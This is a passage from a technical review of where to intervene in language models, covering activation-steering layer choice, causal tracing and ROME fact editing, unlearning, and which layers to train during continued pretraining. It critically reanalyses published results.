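Its eigenvectors $e_i$ are directions in the stream, and the size of each eigenvalue gives the curvature along that direction. In a sharp direction, a small change to the vector can alter the loss greatly, and by different amounts for different inputs. In a flat direction, the effect is small and more consistent. Azizi and colleagues estimated these directions from 12 prompts, which took about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They then kept only the part of the steering vector that lies in the set $F$ of the 15 flattest directions they had found, and restored its original length:

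$$v_{\text{flat}} \propto \sum_{i \in F} (e_i \cdot v)\, e_i$$

To pick a layer, they propose computing this vector at a few candidates, steering a small validation set at each, and taking the layer with the lowest anti-steer rate, the share of cases in which the vector moves the model away from the desired behaviour. Averaged over ten strengths, their best layers and anti-steer rates were as follows, with the layers they tried in brackets:

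| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21, 0% (7, 14, 21) | 16, 50% (8, 16, 24) | 15, 47% (8, 15, 21) |
| Sycophancy | 14, 50% (10, 14, 16) | 14, 25% (10, 14, 16) | 19, 59% (19, 20, 21) |
| Toxicity | 10, 36% (10, 16, 22) | 20, 63% (10, 12, 20) | 21, 66% (8, 15, 21) |
| Refusal | 20, 71% (10, 16, 20) | 10, 31% (10, 16, 20) | 8, 25% (8, 10, 12) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that steering works best at middle to late layers for sentiment and at middle layers for sycophancy, while the best depth for toxicity and refusal varies by model. The table supports this only weakly. They tried three layers in each of the 12 cases, and in eight the best was the shallowest or deepest, so a layer outside that range may work better. Choosing among the three at random would also pick the shallowest or deepest in eight of 12 cases, on average. For sycophancy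 in Mistral, they tried nothing before layer 19, whereas Raj chose layer 13 after a sweep of the same model. In four cases, even the best layer pushed the model the wrong way more than half the time.

This procedure uses curvature to change the vector, then chooses the layer with a small sweep. The curvature figures might still help predict which layer works best. In six of the 12 cases, the chosen layer had the lowest ratio of largest to smallest curvature, and in a seventh it tied for lowest. Four would be expected by chance, but 12 cases are too few to rely on.

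A layer can do badly in a sweep because of a flaw in the steering vector. Removing only the vector's 15 sharpest directions, which held 1–5% of its squared length, improved generated text in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues tested. Without steering, Qwen2.5 refused 78% of harmful requests. The ordinary vector, built to strengthen refusal, lowered the refusal rate to 36–44%. The cleaned vector raised it to 88–98% at the same layers, which a sweep with the ordinary vector would have rejected.

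Steering success also depends on how the vector is made. Ye and colleagues averaged success over four kinds of steering task and three models, searching for the best layers and strength each time. Steering succeeded 48% of the time with vectors read at the last token of an instruction, just before the model answers, and 20% of the time with vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour. A layer sweep therefore finds the best layer only for the kind of vector it tests.

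### Why the middle often does well

The usual account is that later layers reshape or correct a change made early, while a change made late leaves too few layers to act on it. The sum of contributions in the residual stream shows what this means. If $\Delta_k$ is the normal contribution of layer $k$ and $\Delta'_k$ its contribution under steering, adding $\alpha v$ after layer $l$ changes the final stream by

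$$h'_L - h_L = \alpha v + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \big(\Delta'_k - \Delta_k\big)$$

A steering vector affects the output both directly and through the later layers' response to it. If it is added after the last layer, it has only the direct effect and, apart from normalisation, raises and lowers the logits of the same tokens by the same amounts at every position. A vector for sadness would favour "sad" even where the grammar calls for "the". When more layers follow, the model can turn the added concept into words that fit the sentence. But those layers can also cancel the vector, and the more of them there are, the more the final result can differ from the vector's direct effect.

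Later layers change the effect of a steering vector, which can help steering as well as weaken it. Heyman and Vandeputte compared how the stream changes under a steering vector and under a written instruction to show the same trait. Their error measure is 1 when the steered stream is as far from the instructed one as an unsteered stream would be. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering a single layer towards sycophancy raised the error above 1 at that layer, but it fell below 1 in later layers. They suggest that the model partly returns to its default behaviour. A full return would only bring the error back to 1, so the later layers also made the vector's effect more like that of an instruction.

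The account could also explain why the best layers are deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Llama. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in Llama models begin to reinforce the residual stream around mid-depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, this change comes later, at a relative depth of 0.75. In both families, most of the layers where Raj found steering worked best are somewhat before the change. This suggests a link, but two families are too few to establish one.

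An early vector might also fail because it doesn't represent the behaviour, even if no later layer interferes. This explanation fits most sweeps equally well, because researchers usually read the vector at the layer where they add it. Sycophancy, for example, depends on what a user's sentence means, which the first layers have not yet computed. Adding a vector from a middle layer at an early one would help separate the two explanations.

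Middle layers don't always work best. Steering a fact may work only in late layers, and in the three models that Zeng and colleagues tested, the best depth depended on whether vectors were transferred from text to images or from images to text. They steered blocks of layers around a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up. Vectors made from text worked best on images in the middle block in all three models. Vectors made from images worked best on text in the early block of UniAR and in the late block of Emu3.5 and Liquid. The score divides the effect of the transferred vector by that of a vector made from the same kind of data it steers, so a high score in late layers may partly reflect a weak comparison vector.

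### Three layers or all of them

If the middle layers are the right place to add steering vectors, adding them at other layers as well should not help. Popp and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked Qwen3-4B to write a scientific abstract from an outline in the style of an author, given three of the author's abstracts. They subtracted the activations of a neutral abstract that the model had written about the same paper from those of each example, so that the vector would represent style and not topic. They then used a classifier to attribute each new abstract to one of 203 candidate authors.

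The classifier was right for 53.2% of real abstracts and 31.0% of abstracts written without any information about the author, because authors tend to stick to their topics. Steering can therefore show an effect only between roughly those two values. On the validation set, with full-strength vectors, the results were:

| Layers steered | Style accuracy |
|---|---|
| 18–20 | 36.0% |
| 20–22 | 35.0% |
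| All 36 | 2.5% |

The gap between the two narrow bands is about two abstracts, which is weak evidence about which is better. The collapse from steering every layer is clear. At 2.5%, the text had lost even the topic clues that unsteered abstracts contain. Popp and colleagues suggest that the added vectors accumulate in the stream and push it far from anything that occurred in training. At layers 18–20, one vector is about 30% as long as the stream. If the same ratio held at every layer and the vectors all pointed the same way, three additions would total about 0.9 times the stream's length, and 36 would total about 11 times.

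The comparison thus changes the total steering strength along with the depth. It shows that steering every layer at full strength is ruinous, but it can't show that middle layers work better than early or late ones, because Popp and colleagues tested no early or late band alone. Steering all 36 layers at a twelfth of the strength would have been a fairer test.

Their other experiments suggest that strength was the main problem. They trained a small network to predict a vector for each layer from the three example abstracts, so it could learn a suitable size for each depth. On the test set, these vectors reached 35.0% when added at all 36 layers and 34.0% at layers 18–20 alone. The text was still better with layers 18–20 alone. A judge model preferred that output to the author's real abstract 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for all layers.

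Heyman and Vandeputte found a clear advantage for steering every layer. They trained vectors to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, either at one layer or jointly at all of them, and scored how strongly the output showed three personality traits when coherence was 80 out of 100:

| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 98.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.9 |
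| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 96.1 |

Joint training adjusts each layer's vector to account for the vectors at earlier layers. Averages of activations are computed separately at each layer, so adding them at several layers adds the same difference repeatedly. The advice to steer only a narrow middle band therefore applies to vectors computed as simple averages, and doesn't mean that early and late layers are useless for steering.

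### Models that resist steering

A steered model sometimes follows the vector at first and then returns to its original task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for simple explanations while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They took most of the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and set the strength so that first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. When asked about probability while steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

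Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved after a restart in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

These results depended on which layer was steered. In Gemma-2-27B, McKenzie and colleagues ran every experiment at layers 22 and 34, about 48% and 74% of the way through the model, and kept layer 22 because the model recovered more often there. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, they steered at layer 33 instead of layer 50 because the recoveries were easier to interpret. They suspect that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps correct it, which is the first half of the usual explanation for why depth matters.

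The paper's control experiment complicates this explanation. In it, the unsteered model continued the off-topic beginnings of steered responses. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases and improved about 95% of the time, whereas the steered model restarted in 2–3% of cases on the same prompts and improved about half the time. Reading its own off-topic text can therefore make the model restart, without any later layer detecting the vector. This kind of recovery happens over many tokens, not within one pass through the layers.

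The earlier text alone may not explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With the vector still active, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The text of the correction may be more helpful than the passage, or other processes inside the model may contribute.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing the results could bias them. In Llama they also took the direction from layer 50 and added it at layer 33, so a mismatch between the two layers might have contributed to the resistance. Vectors read from Wikipedia topics at layer 33 itself produced a similar recovery rate, 3.6%, which makes that explanation unlikely. In a layer sweep, short answers can hide recovery. A layer may look effective when the score depends on one answer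 letter, but less effective when the model writes long enough to return to the subject.

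## Whether the layer that holds information is the layer to change

When a measurement detects information at layer $L$, it seems natural to change it there. This assumes that the measurement can identify a specific layer and that an intervention works best where the measurement peaks. Researchers first tested these assumptions on facts. A fact usually has one right answer, so it is easy to check whether an edit worked.

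### Causal tracing and the first edits

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a GPT model retrieves a fact while completing a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal sentence. One records its activations and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
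2. In the corrupted run, one adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer one puts back the activation from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

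*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 for this sentence in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. An activation that raised the corrupted run's probability to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5.

Meng and colleagues found that MLP sublayers across a range of middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. They took this as a sign that these sublayers store facts, and tested the idea with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The last step of an MLP multiplies an internal vector $k$ by a matrix $W$, and the MLP adds the result to the residual stream. ROME records $k$ at the last token of the subject, searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the model give a new answer, and changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$:

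$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the vectors $k$ of many other inputs and helps to keep the edit from affecting them. Multiplying $W'$ by the subject's $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, so the edit acts much like a steering vector, $v^* - Wk$, that the model adds only when the subject comes up. The formula only requires later layers that respond to $v^*$, so the edit can work even if the edited layer never held the old fact.

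Tracing also does not identify a single layer. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring MLP outputs at once, often ten, whereas ROME edits one MLP. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such a trace attributes the fact to several consecutive MLPs. Restoring a state of the residual stream is even more ambiguous, because it changes the input to every later sublayer. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a partial remedy from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits several layers. The remedy is to hold the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring the stream, so that any recovery has to come through attention.

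By default, ROME edits a layer chosen from an average over many facts. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this is layer 6. For many individual facts, however, Hase and colleagues found the largest tracing effects at other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20.

### Do edits work best where tracing points?

Hase and colleagues used this mismatch to test the second assumption fact by fact. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. The dataset supplies a false replacement for each fact, and they used ROME to insert that replacement at each of nine layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so a rise from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. They compared each fact's rewrite score at a layer with its tracing effect there, which they measured by restoring five MLP outputs at a time.

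Facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, as they would be if tracing were a good guide. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit with ROME explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

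These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME almost always succeeded. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so most of the variance comes from failures there, and tracing had little left to explain. But tracing also added little when the choice of layer explained less of the variance. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five editing tasks. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar for paraphrased prompts, GPT-2 XL and another localization method.

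Knowing a fact's location did not help with erasing it, the one of the five tasks where it should help most. Tracing helped slightly, by about 3 points, in a task called fact forcing, which trains the model to give the right answer even with noise on the subject. Tracing measures recovery under the same condition. Ordinary editing adds no noise, so the unedited layers still supply the old answer and the edit has to outweigh them.

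Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at many different layers. An edit at one layer may override information that the model accumulates over five or ten others, whether they come before or after it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging layers can badly damage a transformer. It is less surprising given that Llama 2's middle layers tolerate being reordered, since a vector written at one depth seems to remain usable at others.

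If an edit works at many layers, its success at one layer is also poor evidence that the fact was stored there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch optimised interventions on attention heads and found that randomly chosen heads worked about as well as heads selected by a localization method. To confirm a location by intervening there, a study therefore needs to try the same intervention, tuned equally well, at other locations.

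### Removing a fact instead of overriding it

An edit can change a model's answer while the old fact remains in the residual stream. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that location matters more when the goal is to remove the fact than when it is only to change the answer. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they fine-tuned only the components that each localization method picked. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

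Another way of choosing components worked better. On a set of athletes, they trained a probe at each layer to read the athlete's sport and selected the MLPs where its accuracy rose fastest. The steep rise marks the layers that add the sport to the residual stream rather than only carry it forward. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so for that dataset they first identified the components that write the answer directly to the logits, and then the earlier MLPs that influence the answer through those components.

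Guo and colleagues then replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones and tested the edits in three ways:

| Test after editing | MLPs that look up the fact | Components chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions instead of the original sentence | Gave the new answer far more often, by over 40% | Edit barely carried over |
| Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, testing on the rest | About 20% of the old knowledge returned | Up to 63% returned |
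| Probe for the original sport in early layers | Lowest accuracy of all methods | Close to 100% at its peak |

After the tracing-guided edits, the early layers still retrieved the right sport. The edits had mainly changed how later components turned that sport into an answer, and the model could still give the original answer when the question format changed. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who counted an edit as successful if it changed the answer to the original sentence or a paraphrase of it.

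The advantage did not extend to the task of reassigning every player of one sport to golf, where most methods did about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller groups of athletes, since in the other tasks the knowledge came back too easily or hardly at all. Guo and colleagues also identified the lookup layers by manual analysis, which someone would have to repeat for each new kind of fact.

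In an ordinary pretrained model, an edit guided by localization can fail simply because the localization was wrong. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training knowledge into known weights. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on invented people's email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied existing unlearning methods to half of the groups and checked whether these methods changed the weights trained on those groups' data.

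The existing methods did not concentrate their changes on the weights that held the targeted data. This was measured by AUC, the probability that a weight holding the data is changed more than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the true locations and reached 0.915. But when Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models on other people's data and then asked for each deleted address up to 200 times, the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did.

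This is good evidence that correct localization can make forgetting more durable, but it doesn't help in choosing a layer, because the planted weights were scattered at random across all layers except the last two. Ordinary training also may not confine a fact to so few weights. Boglioni and colleagues also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that successful unlearning did not depend on changing the weights that localization methods select.

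The layer that holds the information to be changed may also hold information worth keeping. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning algorithms on the same data and varied only the model. With all three, models that represented the unwanted and the wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. Two layers that hold a fact equally clearly can therefore differ in how much damage an edit does.

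### Two similar models with opposite results

Findings about fact editing may not apply to steering, which doesn't change the weights. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compares probing with steering in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Two of the models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer, 124-million-parameter architecture and the same training text, but different training losses.

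Zhou and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. To steer, they shifted 50 sentiment features per layer, which they had found with sparse autoencoders, in three neighbouring layers at a time. The swing in the table is the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest pushes in the two directions. Layers count from zero, and the probe column averages the accuracies of the three layers:

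| Model | Layers steered | Probe accuracy | Steering swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 83.3% | 74.2 points |
| MDLM | 7–9 | 84.4% | 70.3 points |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 84.4% | 62.1 points |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.3% | 59.8 points |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 79.9% | 38.8 points |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 82.1% | 90.8 points |

In MDLM, probe accuracy peaks at layer 8 (84.7%), but steering is strongest at layers 5–7. In SEDD, the deeper layers are better for both probing and steering. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore work well in SEDD but lose about 12 points of swing in MDLM.

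The MDLM gap is weak evidence of a conflict between the probing and steering peaks, because the probe barely distinguishes the layers. Its accuracy is 0.7 points higher at layer 8 than at layer 7, a difference of 14 of the 2,000 reviews, while the steering swing varies by more than 14 points between windows. The true steering peak may also be earlier, since Zhou and colleagues tried no window that started before layer 5. Steering the strongest window, layers 5–7, reduced fluency more, with a perplexity of 51 compared with 43 for layers 9–11, so its advantage might shrink at equal perplexity.

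Zhou and colleagues attribute the MDLM result to distance from the output, since an earlier change passes through more layers that can amplify it. SEDD has the same number of layers after each window but shows the opposite pattern, so distance alone can't be the reason. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss, but they compare only one small model per loss, so any other difference between the two models could be responsible.

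The results from their larger models are inconclusive. LLaDA, which has 32 layers, uses the same type of loss as MDLM, and Zhou and colleagues describe its pattern as similar to MDLM's. Its strongest individual sentiment features are at layer 14, while steering works best at layer 26, where steering that single layer gives a swing of 67 points. But the probe is also nearly at its peak at layer 26 (98.0%, against 98.1% at layer 23), so LLaDA looks more like SEDD when probing is compared with steering.

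### The last layer of LLaVA

The number of layers after the intervention matters most clearly at the very end of a model. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) steers LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and sometimes mentions objects that are not there. The steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations with the image visible and with it masked, minus the part that reflects what the model would guess from language alone. The method adds this vector only when the current activation points too little in the vector's direction.

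With the steering strength fixed, they tried each of the last five layers, 27 to 31, on held-out yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. They measured F1, which falls when the model misses objects that are present or names ones that are absent. F1 was 82.10 at layer 27, rose to 88.64 at layer 30 and fell to 72.40 at layer 31. The unsteered model scored between 82 and 87 on separate test questions, depending on their difficulty, so steering at the last layer was probably worse than not steering.

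Alvi and colleagues point out that the last layer may separate right from wrong answers well, but no later layer can carry a change made there onward. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a layer by separability. Their sweep fits this explanation, but because they computed a new vector at every layer, the drop could also come from the last layer's vector, which may favour particular words instead of what is in the image. Adding the layer 30 vector at layer 31 would show how much of the drop comes from the position alone.

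The result also does not show that layer 30 is the best place to steer LLaVA, because Alvi and colleagues tested no early or middle layers. And a yes-or-no answer may need less processing after the steered layer than a paragraph would. They repeated the sweep for a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, instead of reusing the layer number.

### When location is a useful guide

Editing almost any layer of GPT-J except the last can change a single answer, and tracing the fact first doesn't improve the choice of layer. Tracing is worth the effort when the old knowledge must not return under new wording or after further training, but it then has to identify the layers that add the information.

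Localization can help with choices other than the layer. Causal tracing highlighted the last token of the subject, and Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens, even though tracing did not help in choosing the layer.

Knowing which layers hold a concept can at most narrow the search for where to steer to the layers between where the model has computed the concept and where it has finished using it. Probes often can't identify either limit. In MDLM, for example, a probe can read sentiment with 80.9% accuracy at layer 0, from the words alone, and still with 84.4% accuracy at the last layer. Only a sweep with the intended steering vector can rank the layers within these limits, and it should include layers where probe accuracy is slightly below its peak.

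## Splitting a model into a shallow and a deep part

Some methods divide a model's layers into a shallow group and a deep group and treat the two differently, instead of picking one layer. For example, a team with little computing power may train the first layers on new text and freeze the rest. In a model with $L$ layers, the shallow group is layers 1 to $b$ and the deep group is layers $b+1$ to $L$, where $b$ is the split point.

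A split point divides the layers into two groups that are treated differently, and only the result of that treatment matters. A split can therefore work well even in a model whose computation changes gradually, unlike a stage border, which is a claim about what the model computes. A split point also differs from the best steering layer, where adding one vector changes behaviour most with acceptable side effects. It may tolerate small errors better than a steering layer does, since moving it by one changes the treatment of a single layer.

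### Three ways to set the boundary

The simplest way to split a model is at a fixed fraction of its depth, such as half. This needs no measurement, and it has some support from the finding that layers at similar relative depths resemble each other across models. Steering researchers usually use fixed fractions only to narrow the search for a layer. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, try every second layer between 25% and 80% of depth and keep the one that scores best on validation data. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes using a test on 64 harmful prompts to choose among four layers, at about 50%, 65%, 77% and 90% of depth.

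That list leaves out almost all of the first half of the layers, where Raj found 20 of the 21 best layers in three 32-layer models. Practical limits can also rule out a chosen depth. McKenzie and colleagues aimed for 60% of depth in every model, but the sparse autoencoders they needed for Gemma-2-27B existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34, none of which is close to 60%.

Another approach takes some measurement at every layer and splits the model where it visibly changes. *Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) runs a block of middle layers several times to improve reasoning. To choose the block, the paper measures the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream, as Gromov and colleagues did for pruning. In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, this angle falls steeply at first, levels off in the middle and rises again near the output. An algorithm called Kneedle finds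 the bend in a curve, roughly the point farthest from a straight line between its ends. Applied from both ends, it assigned the first seven layers to the shallow part, the last five to the deep part and the four between them to the repeated block.

They then trained models with the four-layer block in other positions. The measured position gave the best maths scores, but the best block for reading comprehension started four layers earlier. The exact boundaries may not matter much for maths. With the same computation, repeating the middle 12 layers twice gave an average maths score of 29.3%, against 29.6% for repeating the measured four layers four times. The gap was larger on broader knowledge and reasoning tests, at 47.6% against 50.2%.

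The depth of the change also depends on how it is measured. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave three models prompts about calendar arithmetic, such as what month comes four months after March. Shifting the stream at the starting month towards another month worked mainly in the early layers, while shifting the stream at the last token towards a different answer worked mainly in the late ones. They took the depth at which the two effects were closest as the change point, which was about two-thirds of the way up. The measures that Csordás and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B change near the middle. Since Haim and McNamee's two interventions act on different tokens, their change point may mostly mark the depth at which information about the month reaches the last token.

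One can also skip such measurements and compare outcomes directly. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) tests an intervention on neurons at each of a model's 36 layers. The intervention raised validation accuracy at 21 of them, with the largest gain, 1.17 percentage points, at layer 18. Intervening at those 21 layers together gave an accuracy of 32.92%, compared with 31.56% for the unchanged model and 29.41% for intervening at all 36. Layers chosen this way need not be adjacent, so the best choice may not correspond to any single split point.

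*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later method for repeating middle layers, combined measurement with search. In 28-layer Qwen3 models, the angle measurement identified three layers, and the method used those. In the 36-layer models, the measurement located a broad middle span, but the layers that turned the stream least were not the best ones to repeat, so the final choice required search. In the 8-billion-parameter model, repeating layers 15–17 improved accuracy more than repeating the measured core, layers 18–20. Repeating layers 27–29 gave almost no improvement.

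A search is practical when each trial takes minutes, but much less so when each trial is a long training run. A 28-layer model has 27 possible split points. One method for choosing layers took 107 hours to train half of a small model on an eight-GPU server. At 107 hours per run, trying all 27 split points on the same server would take about four months.

### LayerTracer's two measures

That method is LayerTracer, which *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents for continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on raw text, often from a new field or language. LayerTracer selects the layers to train using two measurements of the original model.

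Both use short prompts about opposites, such as "Example:hot->Cold, big-Small; Query:cold->". Let $t^*$ be the token that the model ranks first at the end, whether or not it is right, and let $p_l$ be the probability that the logit lens gives this token at layer $l$. The first measure is the relative change in that probability from one layer to the next:

$$R_l = \frac{\lvert p_l - p_{l-1} \rvert}{p_l + \epsilon}$$

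The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. Wu and colleagues call the set of layers with a ratio above zero the Task Particle and interpret it as where the model carries out the task.

The second measure, layer-wise sensitivity, tests how much the model still relies on the examples. After layer $l$, one sets the stream to zero at every token of the examples, leaves the query's tokens alone and runs the remaining layers. If $P$ is the normal output distribution and $Q_l$ the disturbed one, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart they are:

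$$\mathrm{JS}(l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M_l) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_l\,\|\,M_l), \qquad M_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q_l)$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The sensitivity of a layer is the relative change in this divergence since the layer before:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS}(l) = \left|\frac{\mathrm{JS}(l) - \mathrm{JS}(l-1)}{\mathrm{JS}(l-1) + \epsilon}\right|$$

On 500 prompts, Wu and colleagues found high ratios mainly in deep layers and high sensitivity mainly in shallow ones. The pattern appeared in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and in Nemotron-12B, a model based on Mamba layers. They therefore recommended freezing the deep layers, to protect the parts that carry out tasks, and training the shallow layers, which they expected to adapt more easily.

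The measures support this conclusion less than their names suggest. Any layer that changes the probability has a ratio above zero, so the Task Particle can include nearly every layer, and only the size of the ratio distinguishes one layer from another. The ratio also exaggerates falls in probability, giving 0.75 for a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 but 3 for a fall from 0.4 to 0.1. Since the logit lens often misses information in early layers, high ratios in deep layers may show only where the answer becomes readable as a token.

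Sensitivity measures change from one layer to the next, not how much the model relies on the examples. If disturbing the examples after layers 1 to 4 gives JS divergences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0 at layer 2, 0.67 at layer 3 and 0 at layer 4. Layer 2 counts as insensitive even though disturbing the examples there does as much damage as at layer 1. The high value at layer 3 probably means that the query's tokens have by then taken up most of what they need from the examples.

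Both measurements disturb or read activations, whereas training changes weights, so neither tests how a layer responds to training. A layer where the model is still processing the examples in its prompt may not learn new text well. The prompts are also narrow. In all ten that Wu and colleagues print, the answer already appears in the examples, as "hot" does in the prompt above, so the model could find it by reversing one of the example pairs.

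### Training one half of Qwen3-0.6B

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. They split the model at its midpoint, layer 14, to give both halves the same number of trainable weights, and they do not claim that this is the best boundary. They trained only the first half in one run, only the second half in another, and all layers in a third. Each run used about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. Training either half took 107–112 hours, compared with 141 hours for the whole model.

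They scored the models on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese multiple-choice tests with four options per question. In the table, "written" means that the right answer appeared in the first 16 tokens of the model's output, and "likelihood" means that the model gave the right option the highest probability. All scores are percentages:

| Layers trained | C-Eval, written | C-Eval, likelihood | CMMLU, written | CMMLU, likelihood |
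|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 29.40 | 29.55 | 28.25 | 28.42 |
| All 28 | 26.62 | 26.32 | 25.11 | 25.27 |
| 15–28 | 25.39 | 25.55 | 25.17 | 25.61 |

Training the shallow half gave the best score in every column and in each of the four subject groups of both tests. Training the deep half changed the same number of weights and did worse, so the number of trained weights can't explain the result. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 15.72% over training the deep half across both tests, but that figure matches C-Eval alone. With CMMLU included, the average is about 13.7%.

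Random guessing would score 25% under likelihood scoring, so the comparison is between one model slightly above chance and two nearly at chance. On CMMLU, training all layers did no better than training the deep half. With scores this close to chance, a bias toward one answer letter could affect the results. For example, if 29% of the right answers were "C", a model that always chose "C" would score 29%.

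Wu and colleagues also give no scores for the model before the extra training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the finished chat version of Qwen3-0.6B scores 50.4% on C-Eval when it reasons in writing first. The comparison is rough, since Wu and colleagues started from the base version and limited it to 16 tokens, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the training may have damaged all three models. If so, the experiment shows which half a team can train with less damage, but not training the model at all might have been better.

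The sample outputs from Wu and colleagues fit this reading. In one example, the models had to complete a sentence contrasting Beijing, the capital of China, with Shanghai. The model with trained deep layers drifted into unrelated news-style text. The model with trained shallow layers stayed on topic but wrongly called Shanghai the capital of China after 1949. Wu and colleagues list this second output among the good cases.

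The reported reliability is also misleading. Wu and colleagues give a standard deviation of zero over five repetitions, but they repeated only the evaluation, and without random sampling the same model gives the same answers to the same questions every time. They trained only one model per strategy, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. Agreement between tests and subject groups doesn't show this either, because all the scores come from the same three models.

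A second experiment combined layers from two kinds of model. Wu and colleagues built two hybrids with 550 million parameters, each half pretrained Qwen3 layers and half Mamba-2 layers of the type used in Nemotron, and trained them on the same text:

| Position of the Qwen3 layers | C-Eval, written | C-Eval, likelihood | CMMLU, written | CMMLU, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep half | 20.19 | 29.73 | 20.80 | 28.30 |
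| Shallow half | 16.45 | 25.49 | 16.89 | 24.64 |

Putting the Qwen3 layers in the deep half gave better results in every column, but the comparison may not be fair, because it is unclear which layers were frozen in the second hybrid. In the first hybrid, the Qwen3 layers were frozen and the others were trained. In the second, the Qwen3 layers were trained according to the description of the training, but the table of training times lists the deep half as trained, which would be the Mamba-2 layers. The comparison is fair only if the table is correct, because then the hybrids differ only in the position of the frozen Qwen3 layers.

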